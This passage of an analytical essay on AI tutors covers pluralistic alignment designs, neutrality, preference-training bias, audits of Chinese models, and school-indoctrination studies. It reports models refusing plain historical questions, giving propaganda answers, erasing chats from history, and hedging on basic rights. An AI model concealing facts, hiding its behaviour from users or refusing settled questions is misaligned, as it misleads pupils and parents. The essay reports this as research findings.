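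Gutmann opposes teaching creationism as science in public schools because it imposes "a sectarian religious view on all children". That objection doesn't apply to a tutor at home, where the only pupil is the parent's own child. Sherry's objection, that teaching creationism as settled truth weakens a child's ability to think critically, applies in both settings. Sherry argues that lessons in evolution should give pupils the tools to criticise evolution itself, while creationists who read the Bible literally treat their account as beyond dispute.

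Schrag (2001) argues in *Political Theory and the Teaching of Creationism* that Gutmann treats creationists unfairly, because secular standards of evidence aren't neutral for people whose deepest convictions reject them. He would let a majority of citizens add creationism to the curriculum, as long as it showed no disrespect for anyone and didn't replace the scientific account. The parent's setting fails even this test if it removes the 66-million-year date.

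The parent also may not want what she has asked for. In *Evolution, Creationism, and Fairness*, Warnick (2009) argues that if schools teach rival views, they must present each in its strongest form. If a lesson treats Genesis as a scientific theory, the case for evolution includes the scientific evidence against Genesis. A fair tutor would have to explain to the girl why geologists reject a creation in seven days. A parent who wants to protect her daughter's faith from that challenge would do better to have the tutor present creation as a religious belief.

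The tutor should therefore give the scientific age and briefly explain how geologists know it. It can add that her family believes God made the world more recently, that other religious people accept the scientific age, and that she can talk to her parents about it. It doesn't need to tell her that Genesis is false. If her parents would rather discuss fossils with her themselves, the tutor could tell her that they have asked it to leave the subject to them. She would know there was more to find out and could ask a teacher. This setting is tolerable when she is 8 or 10, but at 13 it would get in the way of her biology homework, and at 17 she should be able to switch it off.

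If the developer won't teach creation as science, it should tell the parent so when she chooses her settings and offer to teach it as a religious belief, instead of accepting her instruction and quietly ignoring it. She might then buy a tutor from a company that will do as she asks, and in the United States the First Amendment would probably protect that company's right to sell it.

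## What a pluralist tutor would do

When the girl asks how old a fossil is, a tutor can give the scientific answer first and then explain her family's belief. If she asks at 16 whether abortion should be legal, there is no settled answer to give first, so a pluralist tutor would present several reasonable positions. Researchers have proposed three designs for this, but somebody still has to decide which positions are reasonable.

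### Pluralism, relativism, reasonable disagreement and neutrality

Isaiah Berlin, the best-known modern defender of value pluralism, held that liberty, equality, mercy and other goods are all real, that they conflict, and that no common scale ranks them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) concedes that most of machine learning is incompatible with the view that values can't be traded off. A value pluralist can still say without qualification that slavery was wrong, because it destroyed liberty and nothing it secured could make up for that.

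A moral relativist would object to "full stop" because she thinks a moral claim is true only by the standards of some society or person. On her view, slavery is wrong by our standards and was acceptable by the standards of a slaveholding society, and there is no further fact about who was right.

Disagreement is reasonable, in John Rawls's sense, when people who think carefully and want to deal fairly with one another still reach different conclusions about religion and morality. They disagree because the evidence is complex and their different life experiences affect how they weigh it, though one of them may still be right.

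Neutrality is a rule of conduct, usually for a state. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote Rawls's definition: a neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole view of life and of right and wrong. Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that he thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because institutions always end up encouraging some ways of life over others.

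A developer who wants a tutor to explain several views on abortion needs to accept only that reasonable people can disagree about it, and doesn't have to decide whether Berlin or the relativist is right.

### Why conflicting mandates don't prove relativism

China, the European Union and the United States make different demands of a tutor, and it is tempting to conclude that right and wrong simply differ by country. The argument would run:

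1. Countries have different moral rules.
2. If there were moral truths that held everywhere, countries would have converged on them.
3. So there are none, and each country's rules are right for that country.

The second step is false for facts. Governments disagree about what happened in Beijing in June 1989, but whether the killings happened doesn't depend on which country you are in. The step looks doubtful for morality too. By 1850 Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire and the United States had not, yet few people today would say that each country was right for itself.

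A relativist can reply that evidence would settle the dispute about 1989 for anyone free to look at it, whereas people often still disagree about morality after they agree on the facts. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people's moral codes mostly reflect the way of life they grew up in, which would explain why the codes differ without assuming any moral truths. His argument has some force for abortion, but value pluralism explains the lasting disagreement at least as well. If a woman's liberty and the protection of the fetus both matter, and no scale ranks them, informed people will keep disagreeing.

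Mandates are also weak evidence of what a society believes, because governments write them, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. Relativism would be a poor foundation for a pluralist tutor, because if a society's standards decide what is right, a tutor in a society with a single official view should teach only that view.

### Three designs and one divided population

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralist. *M* stands for the model, *x* for a question and *y* for an answer.

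- **Overton pluralism** takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If *W(x)* is the set of all reasonable answers to *x*, the model should present the whole set: *M(x) = W(x)*.
- **Steerable pluralism** lets someone name a perspective *a*, such as a religion or a school of philosophy. The model's answer *M(x, a)* should follow faithfully from that perspective.
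- **Distributional pluralism** copies the spread of opinion in a population *G*. The model should give each answer as often as people in *G* would: *P<sub>M</sub>(y | x) ≈ P<sub>G</sub>(y | x)*.

Suppose 55% of people in a country think abortion should be legal on request in early pregnancy (A), 30% would allow it only in limited circumstances (B), and 15% would ban it (C). A hundred pupils each ask a tutor, in separate conversations, whether abortion should be legal.

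| Design | What the hundred pupils get |
|---|---|
| Overton | All 100 get A, B and C, with the reasons for each |
| Steerable | Each gets the case for the perspective she names |
| Distributional | 55 get A, 30 get B and 15 get C |
| Preference training, taken to its limit | All 100 get A |

The distributional tutor is the least suitable for teaching. Across the hundred conversations, its answers exactly match the spread of opinion in the country, but each child hears only one opinion, chosen at random. The figures behind those answers are useful when a pupil asks what people in her country think, but the tutor should then give her the percentages.

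The last row needs some explanation. Preference training adjusts a model to get a high score, called the reward, on a prediction of what raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that a model that only maximises this reward will give only the majority's answer. To limit this, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by *e*<sup>reward/β</sup>.

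Suppose the model's answers start out with the same split as the country's opinions, and the reward for each answer is the logarithm of its share of support, as the standard model of people's choices implies. Training then raises each share to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With β = 1, the split of 55, 30 and 15 becomes 73, 22 and 5. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it becomes 95, 5 and nearly 0. The paper proposes a different penalty that would keep the model's answers in line with the raters' preferences.

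Real training may have a weaker effect, since Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data barely changed small models' stances on abortion. Raters may also prefer an overview to any single opinion. If they do, all hundred pupils would get the overview, and preference training would have accidentally produced something like an Overton tutor.

### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest measure for the distributional design is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, so zero is a perfect match. For the tutor that always answers A, the distance is ½ × (0.45 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.45. For the tutor that answers 73, 22 and 5, it is about 0.18.

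Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that one such number can hide serious failures. A tutor that split its answers 60, 40 and 0 would score 0.15, better than the one that answers 73, 22 and 5, even though it leaves out a view that about one person in seven holds. A national average can also hide errors about groups. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose an option, and a model that swaps the two percentages matches the national average exactly while being badly wrong about both groups.

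The Overton design needs two measures. Coverage is the share of people's reasonable views that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of views in the answer that people hold. If there are three reasonable views, A, B and C, a tutor that presented A, B and an invented fourth position would score two thirds on both. Without validity, a tutor could improve its score by padding its answers with positions nobody defends.

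The test for the steerable design is whether naming a perspective brings the model's answers closer to those of the people who hold it. Suppose the members of a religious group split 20, 40 and 40 percent among answers A, B and C to a question about abortion, and a model answers A by default. Told to answer as a member of the group, it answers C every time. Its distance from the group falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so it passes the test, but it presents a divided group as unanimous. This matters if a pupil is using the tutor to find out what her neighbours believe.

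### What researchers have found

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested coverage of viewpoints with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions about politics and values. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of the questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their own view. The study grouped people by their votes and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if the group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

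On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints. Pooling the best answers from all eight would have covered 69%. Weighting each viewpoint by how many people held it raised the average to 48%. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 52%, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that. So the models often left even the largest group unsatisfied, rather than simply siding with it.

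The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared the models' coverage scores with results from an earlier study of perceived political slant, and found that models with better coverage tended to be seen as more slanted (r = −0.41). With only seven models, that could easily be chance. But a bland answer could plausibly seem neutral because it leaves out the views that would annoy someone.

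Models can learn to cover more perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. Their model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 37% higher on their accuracy test than one with 20 billion. But the listed perspectives came from a dataset that a machine wrote and people reviewed. Because the training teaches a model to reproduce a list, someone still has to decide which perspectives belong on it.

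The harm from ordinary training is clearest in the distributional design. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared three open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. On survey questions from many countries, the gap between the answers of Google's Gemma and people's answers grew from 0.094 to 0.270, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. When the researchers instead trained the original model on a large set of other tasks with many valid answers, the gap fell to 0.077. The other two models, retrained the same way, also matched people's answers much better than their instruction-trained versions did, but all three were weaker than those versions on general tests.

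Models are less varied than people in creative work too. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, gave small open models tasks such as thinking of uses for a rope and writing Harry Potter stories. About 89% of the answers in one human sample had a close match in a second human sample. The models' answers closely matched between 35% and 47% of that first sample, depending on the task, and mostly the typical answers. The tasks weren't moral or political, but a tutor that helps with essays could narrow pupils' ideas in the same way.

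Steering also has gaps. *POW* (2025) asked models to argue for positions across the political spectrum and found that most would not or could not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that combine free markets with social liberalism. Refusing to argue for dictatorship is defensible in a tutor for young children, but failing to argue for free markets combined with social liberalism is harder to excuse, since many mainstream parties in Europe hold such views.

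Models also cover fewer points once the user has revealed a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found this by comparing models' answers with the points that people raised in online discussions. A pupil who mentions her opinion may therefore hear less of the other side.

None of this research tested lessons with children. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that measured Overton coverage separately by country or social group, so a ministry would have little evidence that a tutor covers the views of its own population.

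### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no AI system can be politically neutral. Some of their reasons are philosophical:

- Neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject.
- The middle of the political spectrum is a position too.
- Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

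Other reasons are technical. People with opinions write the training data and rate the answers, and a model balanced on average could still give a slanted answer to any one question.

Any tutor must rest on some values, but these arguments rule out less than the paper's title suggests. The argument about silence concerns neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up on. The argument about the middle rules out a tutor that recommends compromise on abortion, but not one that recommends nothing. Neutrality isn't impossible just because it is hard to verify. A tutor can still try not to favour a side on a particular list of questions, and Fisher and colleagues accept that limited forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values like tolerance. The American federal order's ban on deliberately built-in partisan judgments mostly requires this limited kind of neutrality.

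Fisher and colleagues themselves recommend approximating neutrality. They describe eight techniques, each with a cost:

| Technique | With a pupil who asks about abortion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The tutor declines to answer | She learns nothing and may miss information she needs |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts, such as the current law | It can confuse her or seem to endorse the status quo |
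| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Long answers, and weak views can look as good as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The label may not stop the answer from influencing her |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats every user and comparable topic alike | No adaptation to the pupil, and a shared bias can remain |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors her own politics | She hears less of the other side |
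| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | She can choose among differently biased tutors | Contradictory answers, and some of the tutors may be unsafe |

Reflective neutrality is hardly neutral in a school, because in Timoneda's audit it made GPT's answers on abortion depend on the user's party. Diversity works better for adults, who can compare several products, than for a child whose school has bought only one. For a classroom, the best combination is probably reasonable pluralism on open questions, uniform treatment of pupils, and published test results.

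The paper also shows how pluralism can go wrong. Fisher and colleagues asked four models, all now old, about 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers thought these statements deserved direct answers, but GPT-4o gave a direct answer 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17% of the time. A tutor with this habit would tell pupils that basic rights, such as the declaration's protections against slavery and torture, are a matter of opinion.

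### Deciding what counts as reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A developer may add restrictions, for instance for safety. The evidence criterion and the agreement criterion can give opposite results for the same answer.

More than a third of American adults tell pollsters that God created humans in their present form. That is a significant part of the population, so creationism would count as a reasonable answer in a biology lesson under the second half of the definition, but not under the first, because the evidence for evolution is conclusive. Sorensen and colleagues have a separate category of correct answers, which covers anything that evidence conclusively verifies, and a developer could check for a correct answer before looking for reasonable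 ones. But the category also includes whatever an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds accept, so an answer can still count as correct because it is popular.

Opinion surveys also miss views that people can't safely express. A tutor built on a Chinese survey about the political system would present a narrow range of views and still score well for coverage.

If a developer required a position to have 20% public support before the tutor presented it, the abortion lesson would leave out position C, although 15% of the country holds it and some of its defenders argue for it carefully. With no minimum, the tutor might have to describe a dozen positions to a ten-year-old.

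A better procedure would use evidence and argument to decide whether a question is open, much as Hand's criterion does, and would use surveys only to find positions the developer might have missed. A reviewer would then check each position for serious arguments in its favour, however few people hold it. The reviewer can still misjudge those arguments. Many religious conservatives would say that secular reviewers underrate arguments from scripture. A tutor can partly meet this complaint by explaining the religious argument in the words of people who accept it, but a reviewer who finds the argument weak may leave it out altogether.

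Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could also state how much support or certainty each answer has, so that a fringe view doesn't look equal to a well-supported one. For a tutor, stating certainty is safer, because a pupil who hears that 55% of people hold a view may take that as a reason to agree.

LaCroix argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and that institutions have to keep negotiating the answer. For a pluralist tutor, this would mean publishing which questions it treats as open and why, and hearing appeals from teachers, parents and older pupils. A fixed list would become outdated. One written in 1990 would probably have included whether homosexuality is wrong as an open question.

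### A floor with pluralism above it

Pluralism needs limits, and even its defenders add some. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should state these limits openly and put them first:

1. Many widely held values are ones that AI companies publicly reject. About 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and corporal punishment in the home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions.
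2. A model that faithfully represented people's values would have to endorse such practices wherever they are popular.
3. Developers already train models against some of what people reward, such as flattery and comforting falsehoods.
4. They should therefore fix a floor that doesn't depend on what people prefer, and allow pluralism only above it.

In their scheme, a model should be competent at solving the user's real problem while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within these constraints, it should freely adjust surface matters such as language, holidays and forms of address. It should also adapt its advice to legitimate differences in values, such as how much weight a family gives to the individual or the group. For these differences, they endorse presenting a range of reasonable views. They reject adaptation that would represent values that violate the constraints.

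Kazeev and Phan consider the objection that the floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness is the product of one culture, "a Western post-Enlightenment bundle". They grant that any defence of the floor comes from within some tradition, but reply that each item is judged by something other than popularity. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably.

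This reply succeeds for accuracy. An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is sound, and a Chinese pupil has as much interest as a French one in knowing what happened in 1989. The reply works almost as well for honesty, since people in every culture resent a teacher who deceives them, even if they disagree about tactful omissions.

The objection does expose a gap in the proposed test, though. The test treats a value as open to adaptation if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and either side would respect the floor. No benchmark clearly shows that slavery was wrong. In 1850 a tutor in Georgia could have described slavery accurately, approved of it sincerely and broken no law. Competence doesn't clearly help, because for Kazeev and Phan the user's goal determines which results count. They plainly want to exclude domestic violence and caste segregation, but to do so they also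 need a moral principle, such as the equal dignity of persons. Gutmann's rule of non-discrimination comes close to supplying one. Any such principle is easier to accuse of cultural bias than accuracy is, and a developer would have to defend it with moral arguments.

### How "lawfulness" lets a mandate back in

A floor is meant to hold no matter what a government or user demands. If the floor includes obeying the law, a government can change the floor by passing a law. For example, a model that hides the killings of 1989 complies with Article 4, a Chinese law.

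Kazeev and Phan see the danger and define lawfulness narrowly. They mean the rule of law, in which predictable rules apply to everyone, and they want it mainly to stop a model from helping with bribery, forged evidence and similar abuses. They don't ask a model to obey every statute. When a law conflicts with accuracy or honesty, they distinguish two cases:

- **The law requires an omission.** The developer should comply on the narrowest reading and tell the user that a legal rule affected the answer. If the law forbids that notice, the developer should publish a general description of the restrictions for that country.
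- **The law requires a false statement.** The model should refuse to discuss the topic if the law permits silence. If it doesn't, no answer can satisfy the floor, and the developer must obey or leave the market.

This is sensible advice for a mild law. Their own example is the European right to be forgotten, which makes search engines leave out some results about private individuals. The advice works much less well for a history lesson in China. Censorship rules can also be narrow and predictable, so the appeal to the rule of law doesn't exclude them. A tutor that says it may not discuss June 1989 at least tells the pupil that something is missing. But if the authorities forbid that notice, they are unlikely to allow a public list of banned subjects, and a list published abroad won't reach the pupil. The tutor can't always stay silent either, because the Chinese security standard limits refusals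 and requires models to answer questions about the country's history and political system.

A cleaner solution would drop lawfulness from the floor for what a tutor teaches. The law can still limit what a tutor helps a pupil to do, such as forging a signature or breaking into the school's computers. The law already binds the developer, so listing lawfulness beside accuracy doesn't protect the pupil any further, and it gives a censor an argument. If lawfulness is removed, a tutor that conceals the killings falls below the floor even if every court in the country approves, and the developer can't describe its compliance as a form of integrity.

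## Evidence on what models say and whether teaching changes beliefs

A law that makes a tutor conceal the killings of 1989 would matter little if developers ignored it or pupils took no notice of the tutor. Audits suggest Chinese developers censor their models, sometimes more than the rules require. It is harder to know whether pupils would believe what a tutor tells them. The best evidence comes from changes to school lessons in China, Germany and the United States, and from experiments in which chatbots argued with adults.

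### What Chinese models refuse or get wrong

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that China had censored on social media. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

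| Model | Year tested | Questions refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. Between 8% and 22% of their answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models. DeepSeek had the highest rate, while BaiChuan, which refused most often, was among the most accurate of the Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".

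Censored training text does not seem to be the main reason Chinese models refuse more often than American ones. Chinese developers train their models on text from which censors have already removed a great deal, and this could produce gaps without anyone adding restrictions to a model. But if this were the main cause, the Chinese models should be much franker in English. They refused less often in English, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology or different customers can't explain most of the gap either, because both should also affect harmless subjects, and the Chinese and American models were much closer together on 30 less sensitive questions.

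ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. Its developers' academic roots might also explain its openness, and Pan and Xu say that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. But some direct evidence of pressure comes from a 2025 campaign by China's internet regulator against the misuse of AI. The regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Deliberate compliance is the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

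The censorship can also affect subjects that teachers wouldn't consider political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. A pupil preparing a geography project could get the same refusal and not know why.

### Newer models and the question about Tiananmen Square

Most of the models in that study date from 2023, but audits from 2026 found similar behaviour. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared how models respond to sensitive subjects as the wording grows more extreme. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording got stronger, which is what ordinary safety training should produce. Chinese models refused to answer even the plain question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?". China's pre-release standard doesn't allow models to refuse such a question,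 so these developers seem to be stricter than the standard's text.

Refusals are easier to count than slanted answers. The same audit found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. In one set of 64 Chinese answers, human reviewers classed 29 as propaganda. A ministry that measured only refusals would have missed all 29, and might have preferred a model that gave the Party's account to one that declined to answer.

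Current models differ widely between companies. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help to spread political claims, including 50 factually based criticisms of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. For ten of the models, the compliance rate was less than 10 percentage points lower for the claims about China than for harmless political claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 helped to spread the claims about China more often (83%) than the harmless ones (70%), so its refusals reflect a general caution about politics.

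Models from two Chinese companies refused many requests involving factual claims about China, so their low compliance with false claims partly reflects censorship rather than truthfulness. In at least one case, the provider's service, not the model, did the blocking. A school that ran such a model on its own computers might get different answers than a school that used the company's service. However, the benchmark tested requests for help with political messaging, and a model that won't write a campaign post may still explain the same event to a pupil.

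### Differences by language and by maker

Even an American developer's model can give answers more favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants judge which answer favoured the Chinese government more. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they picked it about half the time, as they would by chance.

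The difference between languages was bigger in the larger models. With another model as the judge, the answer to the Chinese-language question was the more favourable one in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-3.5, and in 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It could therefore affect the answers a Chinese-speaking pupil in Vancouver gets, although no Chinese law applies to her tutor.

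*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) looked for similar differences across more countries. The researchers asked models to describe many political figures in the six official UN languages, and compared how favourably each description portrayed its subject. The judgements differed between models from different regions, and between languages within the same model. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, which national law can't explain. Chinese models made for the domestic market differed from those aimed at users abroad.

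That study's evidence doesn't fully support its title's suggestion that developers pass on their own opinions. A company's country also affects the text its model is trained on, the people who rate the model's answers and the laws the company must obey. Bhatia and colleagues found that developers can also shift a model's stance by accident, so a match between a model's views and its developers' views doesn't show that the developers intended it.

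Refusals can be just as hard to interpret. In the audit *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and the French company Mistral refused questions about political figures most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese. Some Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot popular in China, showed no clear pattern. Some apparent refusals occurred only because the model lacked information about the person. Admitting ignorance is good behaviour in a tutor, and counting it as censorship makes a more honest model look more censored.

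### What a model prefers in a teacher

Most audits ask about politics, but a tutor also needs views about teaching, such as whether to comfort a frustrated child. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, compared the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with those of 23 experts, many of them in education. The study had two parts:

- **Experts.** They rated 48 principles for AI in education over several rounds, seeing the group's ratings before they answered again. They reached consensus on 29 principles in the main round, including critical thinking, tolerance of errors and letting pupils find patterns for themselves.
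- **The model.** Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that followed it, one neutral and one that broke it. He then had GPT-5.1 choose between every possible pair of the 144 scenarios, ten times each, which made 102,960 choices.

GPT-5.1's choices were very consistent. If it chose A over B and B over C, it almost always chose A over C. When the experts agreed with one another, it mostly agreed with them. Its highest-ranked scenario of the 144 was a tutor that adapts automatically to a visual impairment, and its lowest-ranked was a tutor that presents Western culture as superior.

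The experts disagreed about whether an AI tutor should pass on values. Of the 17 who answered the final round, 53% thought active teaching of values and neutrality both had a place, 29% preferred active teaching and 18% preferred neutrality. GPT-5.1's answers were clearly against false balance and in favour of separating facts from opinions. They are compatible with the largest group's view and with Hand's rule that a teacher should teach settled claims as settled, but they don't show that the model's answers on abortion would favour one side.

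Autenrieth also concludes that GPT-5.1 favours emotional support, a subject that split the experts. Only 6% wanted an AI tutor to provide it directly, while 47% wanted the tutor to notice stress and refer the child to a person, and 47% thought both could be right. The model chose scenarios from the emotional category in 60% of comparisons, more than from any other. But that average includes scenarios that broke the principles, so a category can score well because its bad examples are mild. An unfeeling tutor is a milder example than one that sorts pupils by cultural background. A school also can't tell from the percentage whether the model would comfort a distressed pupil or send her to a teacher.

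The experiment tested one model, in German, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". In a real lesson, a tutor could ask the pupil what she wants or combine the two options.

### What fixed questions miss

Auditors need a fixed list of questions to compare models fairly, but the list becomes outdated. Pan and Xu wrote their 145 questions in June 2023, so the questions can't detect censorship of later events. Once researchers publish a list, a developer can also train a model to answer those questions well without changing how it answers others.

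Wording matters too. Pan and Xu note that a model might answer a question about Ai Weiwei differently if the question describes him as an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist. A child may not name a person or event at all, and may only ask why her grandmother won't talk about 1989. Testing a tutor with a single question also can't show how it would answer the fifth follow-up, or how its answers would change once it had learned the family's politics.

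Audits usually test a model through its API, which can leave out filters in the product that a child uses. In manual tests of Ernie Bot's app, Pan and Xu found that some questions made it suggest a new topic and then erase the conversation from the user's history, so a parent who checked the history would see no sign of this. An audit of a tutor therefore has to test the tutor itself, with the school's system prompt, course files and filters, and include long conversations with simulated pupils.

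### A new politics textbook in China

Whether such differences matter depends on whether teaching changes what pupils believe. This is hard to tell from ordinary schooling because pupils who get different lessons usually differ in other ways too. Natural experiments reduce this problem by comparing pupils whose lessons were changed by a reform with otherwise similar pupils whose lessons were not.

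The most relevant study concerns a compulsory politics course. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new senior high school textbooks in different years, and the government openly wanted the politics books to shape students' views. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University students who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. In a given province, students who entered the year before the change used the old books for all three years, and those who entered a year later used the new ones.

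Cantoni and colleagues used a method called difference in differences:

*attitude = year-group average + province average + β × new textbook + individual variation*

Here β is the effect of the new textbook. Suppose trust in officials rises by 0.3 points from one year group to a later one in a province that changed its textbooks, and by 0.1 in a province that didn't. The estimated effect is 0.2, because trust would probably have risen by 0.1 anyway.

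The new books moved attitudes on governance, political institutions and the economy by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the books had not simply made students more trusting.

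Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who changed their minds among those who didn't already agree. If 40 out of 100 students would have held a view anyway and the textbook raises this to 46, it has persuaded 6 of the remaining 60, or 10%. The median rate across all the survey questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. Earlier research estimated a rate of 3% to 8% for the American television channel Fox News.

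Some of this persuasion may have come from information. The word "election" appeared twice in the old politics textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one knew more about China's local elections. A tutor can likewise shift students' opinions by mentioning some facts and not others.

The reform failed at several of its aims. Students did not feel a significantly stronger national identity or work more often with classmates from ethnic minorities. The government wanted to increase their support for protecting the environment, but if anything that support fell. Their political activity hardly changed, although they had few chances to be active. They did invest less in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater doubts about markets. These results are not very encouraging for a ministry that hopes to form character as well as opinions.

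Only 18.6% of invited students took the online survey, so the sample may be unrepresentative. When the researchers approached 446 non-participants in their dormitories, 347 filled in a paper version, and the effects were in the same direction as in the online survey for eight of twelve groups of questions. Students might also have given safe answers instead of honest ones, but 65% rated their trust in local government at 3 out of 5 or lower, which frightened students would be unlikely to do.

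The larger doubt is whether other young people would react the same way. The effect could be larger at Peking University than elsewhere because its students had learned their textbooks unusually well, or smaller because they have a reputation for liberal views and could be harder to persuade.

### Schooling under the Nazis

The effects of teaching can last a lifetime. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. It counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to all three survey questions that were only about Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

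People born in the 1930s, who were children under the Nazis, were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than people born earlier or later, after adjusting for education and several other characteristics. The share among people born earlier or later was 3.6%. Those born in the 1930s also scored 0.35 points higher on average on a broader 1-to-7 scale of anti-Semitism. The difference remained after more than fifty years of democracy and public condemnation of the Holocaust.

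The effect was larger in places that had voted for anti-Semitic parties between 1890 and 1912, long before the Nazis came to power. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that the teaching worked best where it confirmed what local people already believed. A promotion mandate may therefore be most effective when it confirms a majority's existing prejudices, and the minority harmed by those prejudices is most at risk.

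The study can't isolate the influence of schools. Children heard the same message in the Hitler Youth, on the radio and in films. The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town didn't predict the size of the effect, which suggests that schools and youth organisations mattered more. But both were universal, so nobody can separate their influence. The same children also lived through bombing and defeat. The youngest were six when the war ended and had hardly started school.

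### When a ban strengthens what it attacks

Lessons can also have the opposite of their intended effect. During and after the First World War, many American states restricted foreign languages in schools, and Ohio and Indiana passed laws specifically against German. *Backlash* (Fouka, 2016) compared children of German immigrants in those two states with those in neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. It also compared children of school age with people who had already left school, and followed them through later census and army records.

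The ban strengthened the German identity of children with two German parents. As adults, they were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the US Army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more distinctively German names, a change about as large as switching from Ted to Adelbert. In families with one German parent, the effect was weaker or reversed.

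Parents seem to have made up for what the schools took away. The effect was stronger where Germans were a small minority, since children there would not pick up the culture from neighbours, and where there were more Lutherans, whose church schools had taught in German. In a later presentation, Fouka (2023) compared church schools, Sunday schools and German-language services in places with and without a ban, and cited the comparison as direct evidence that families compensated.

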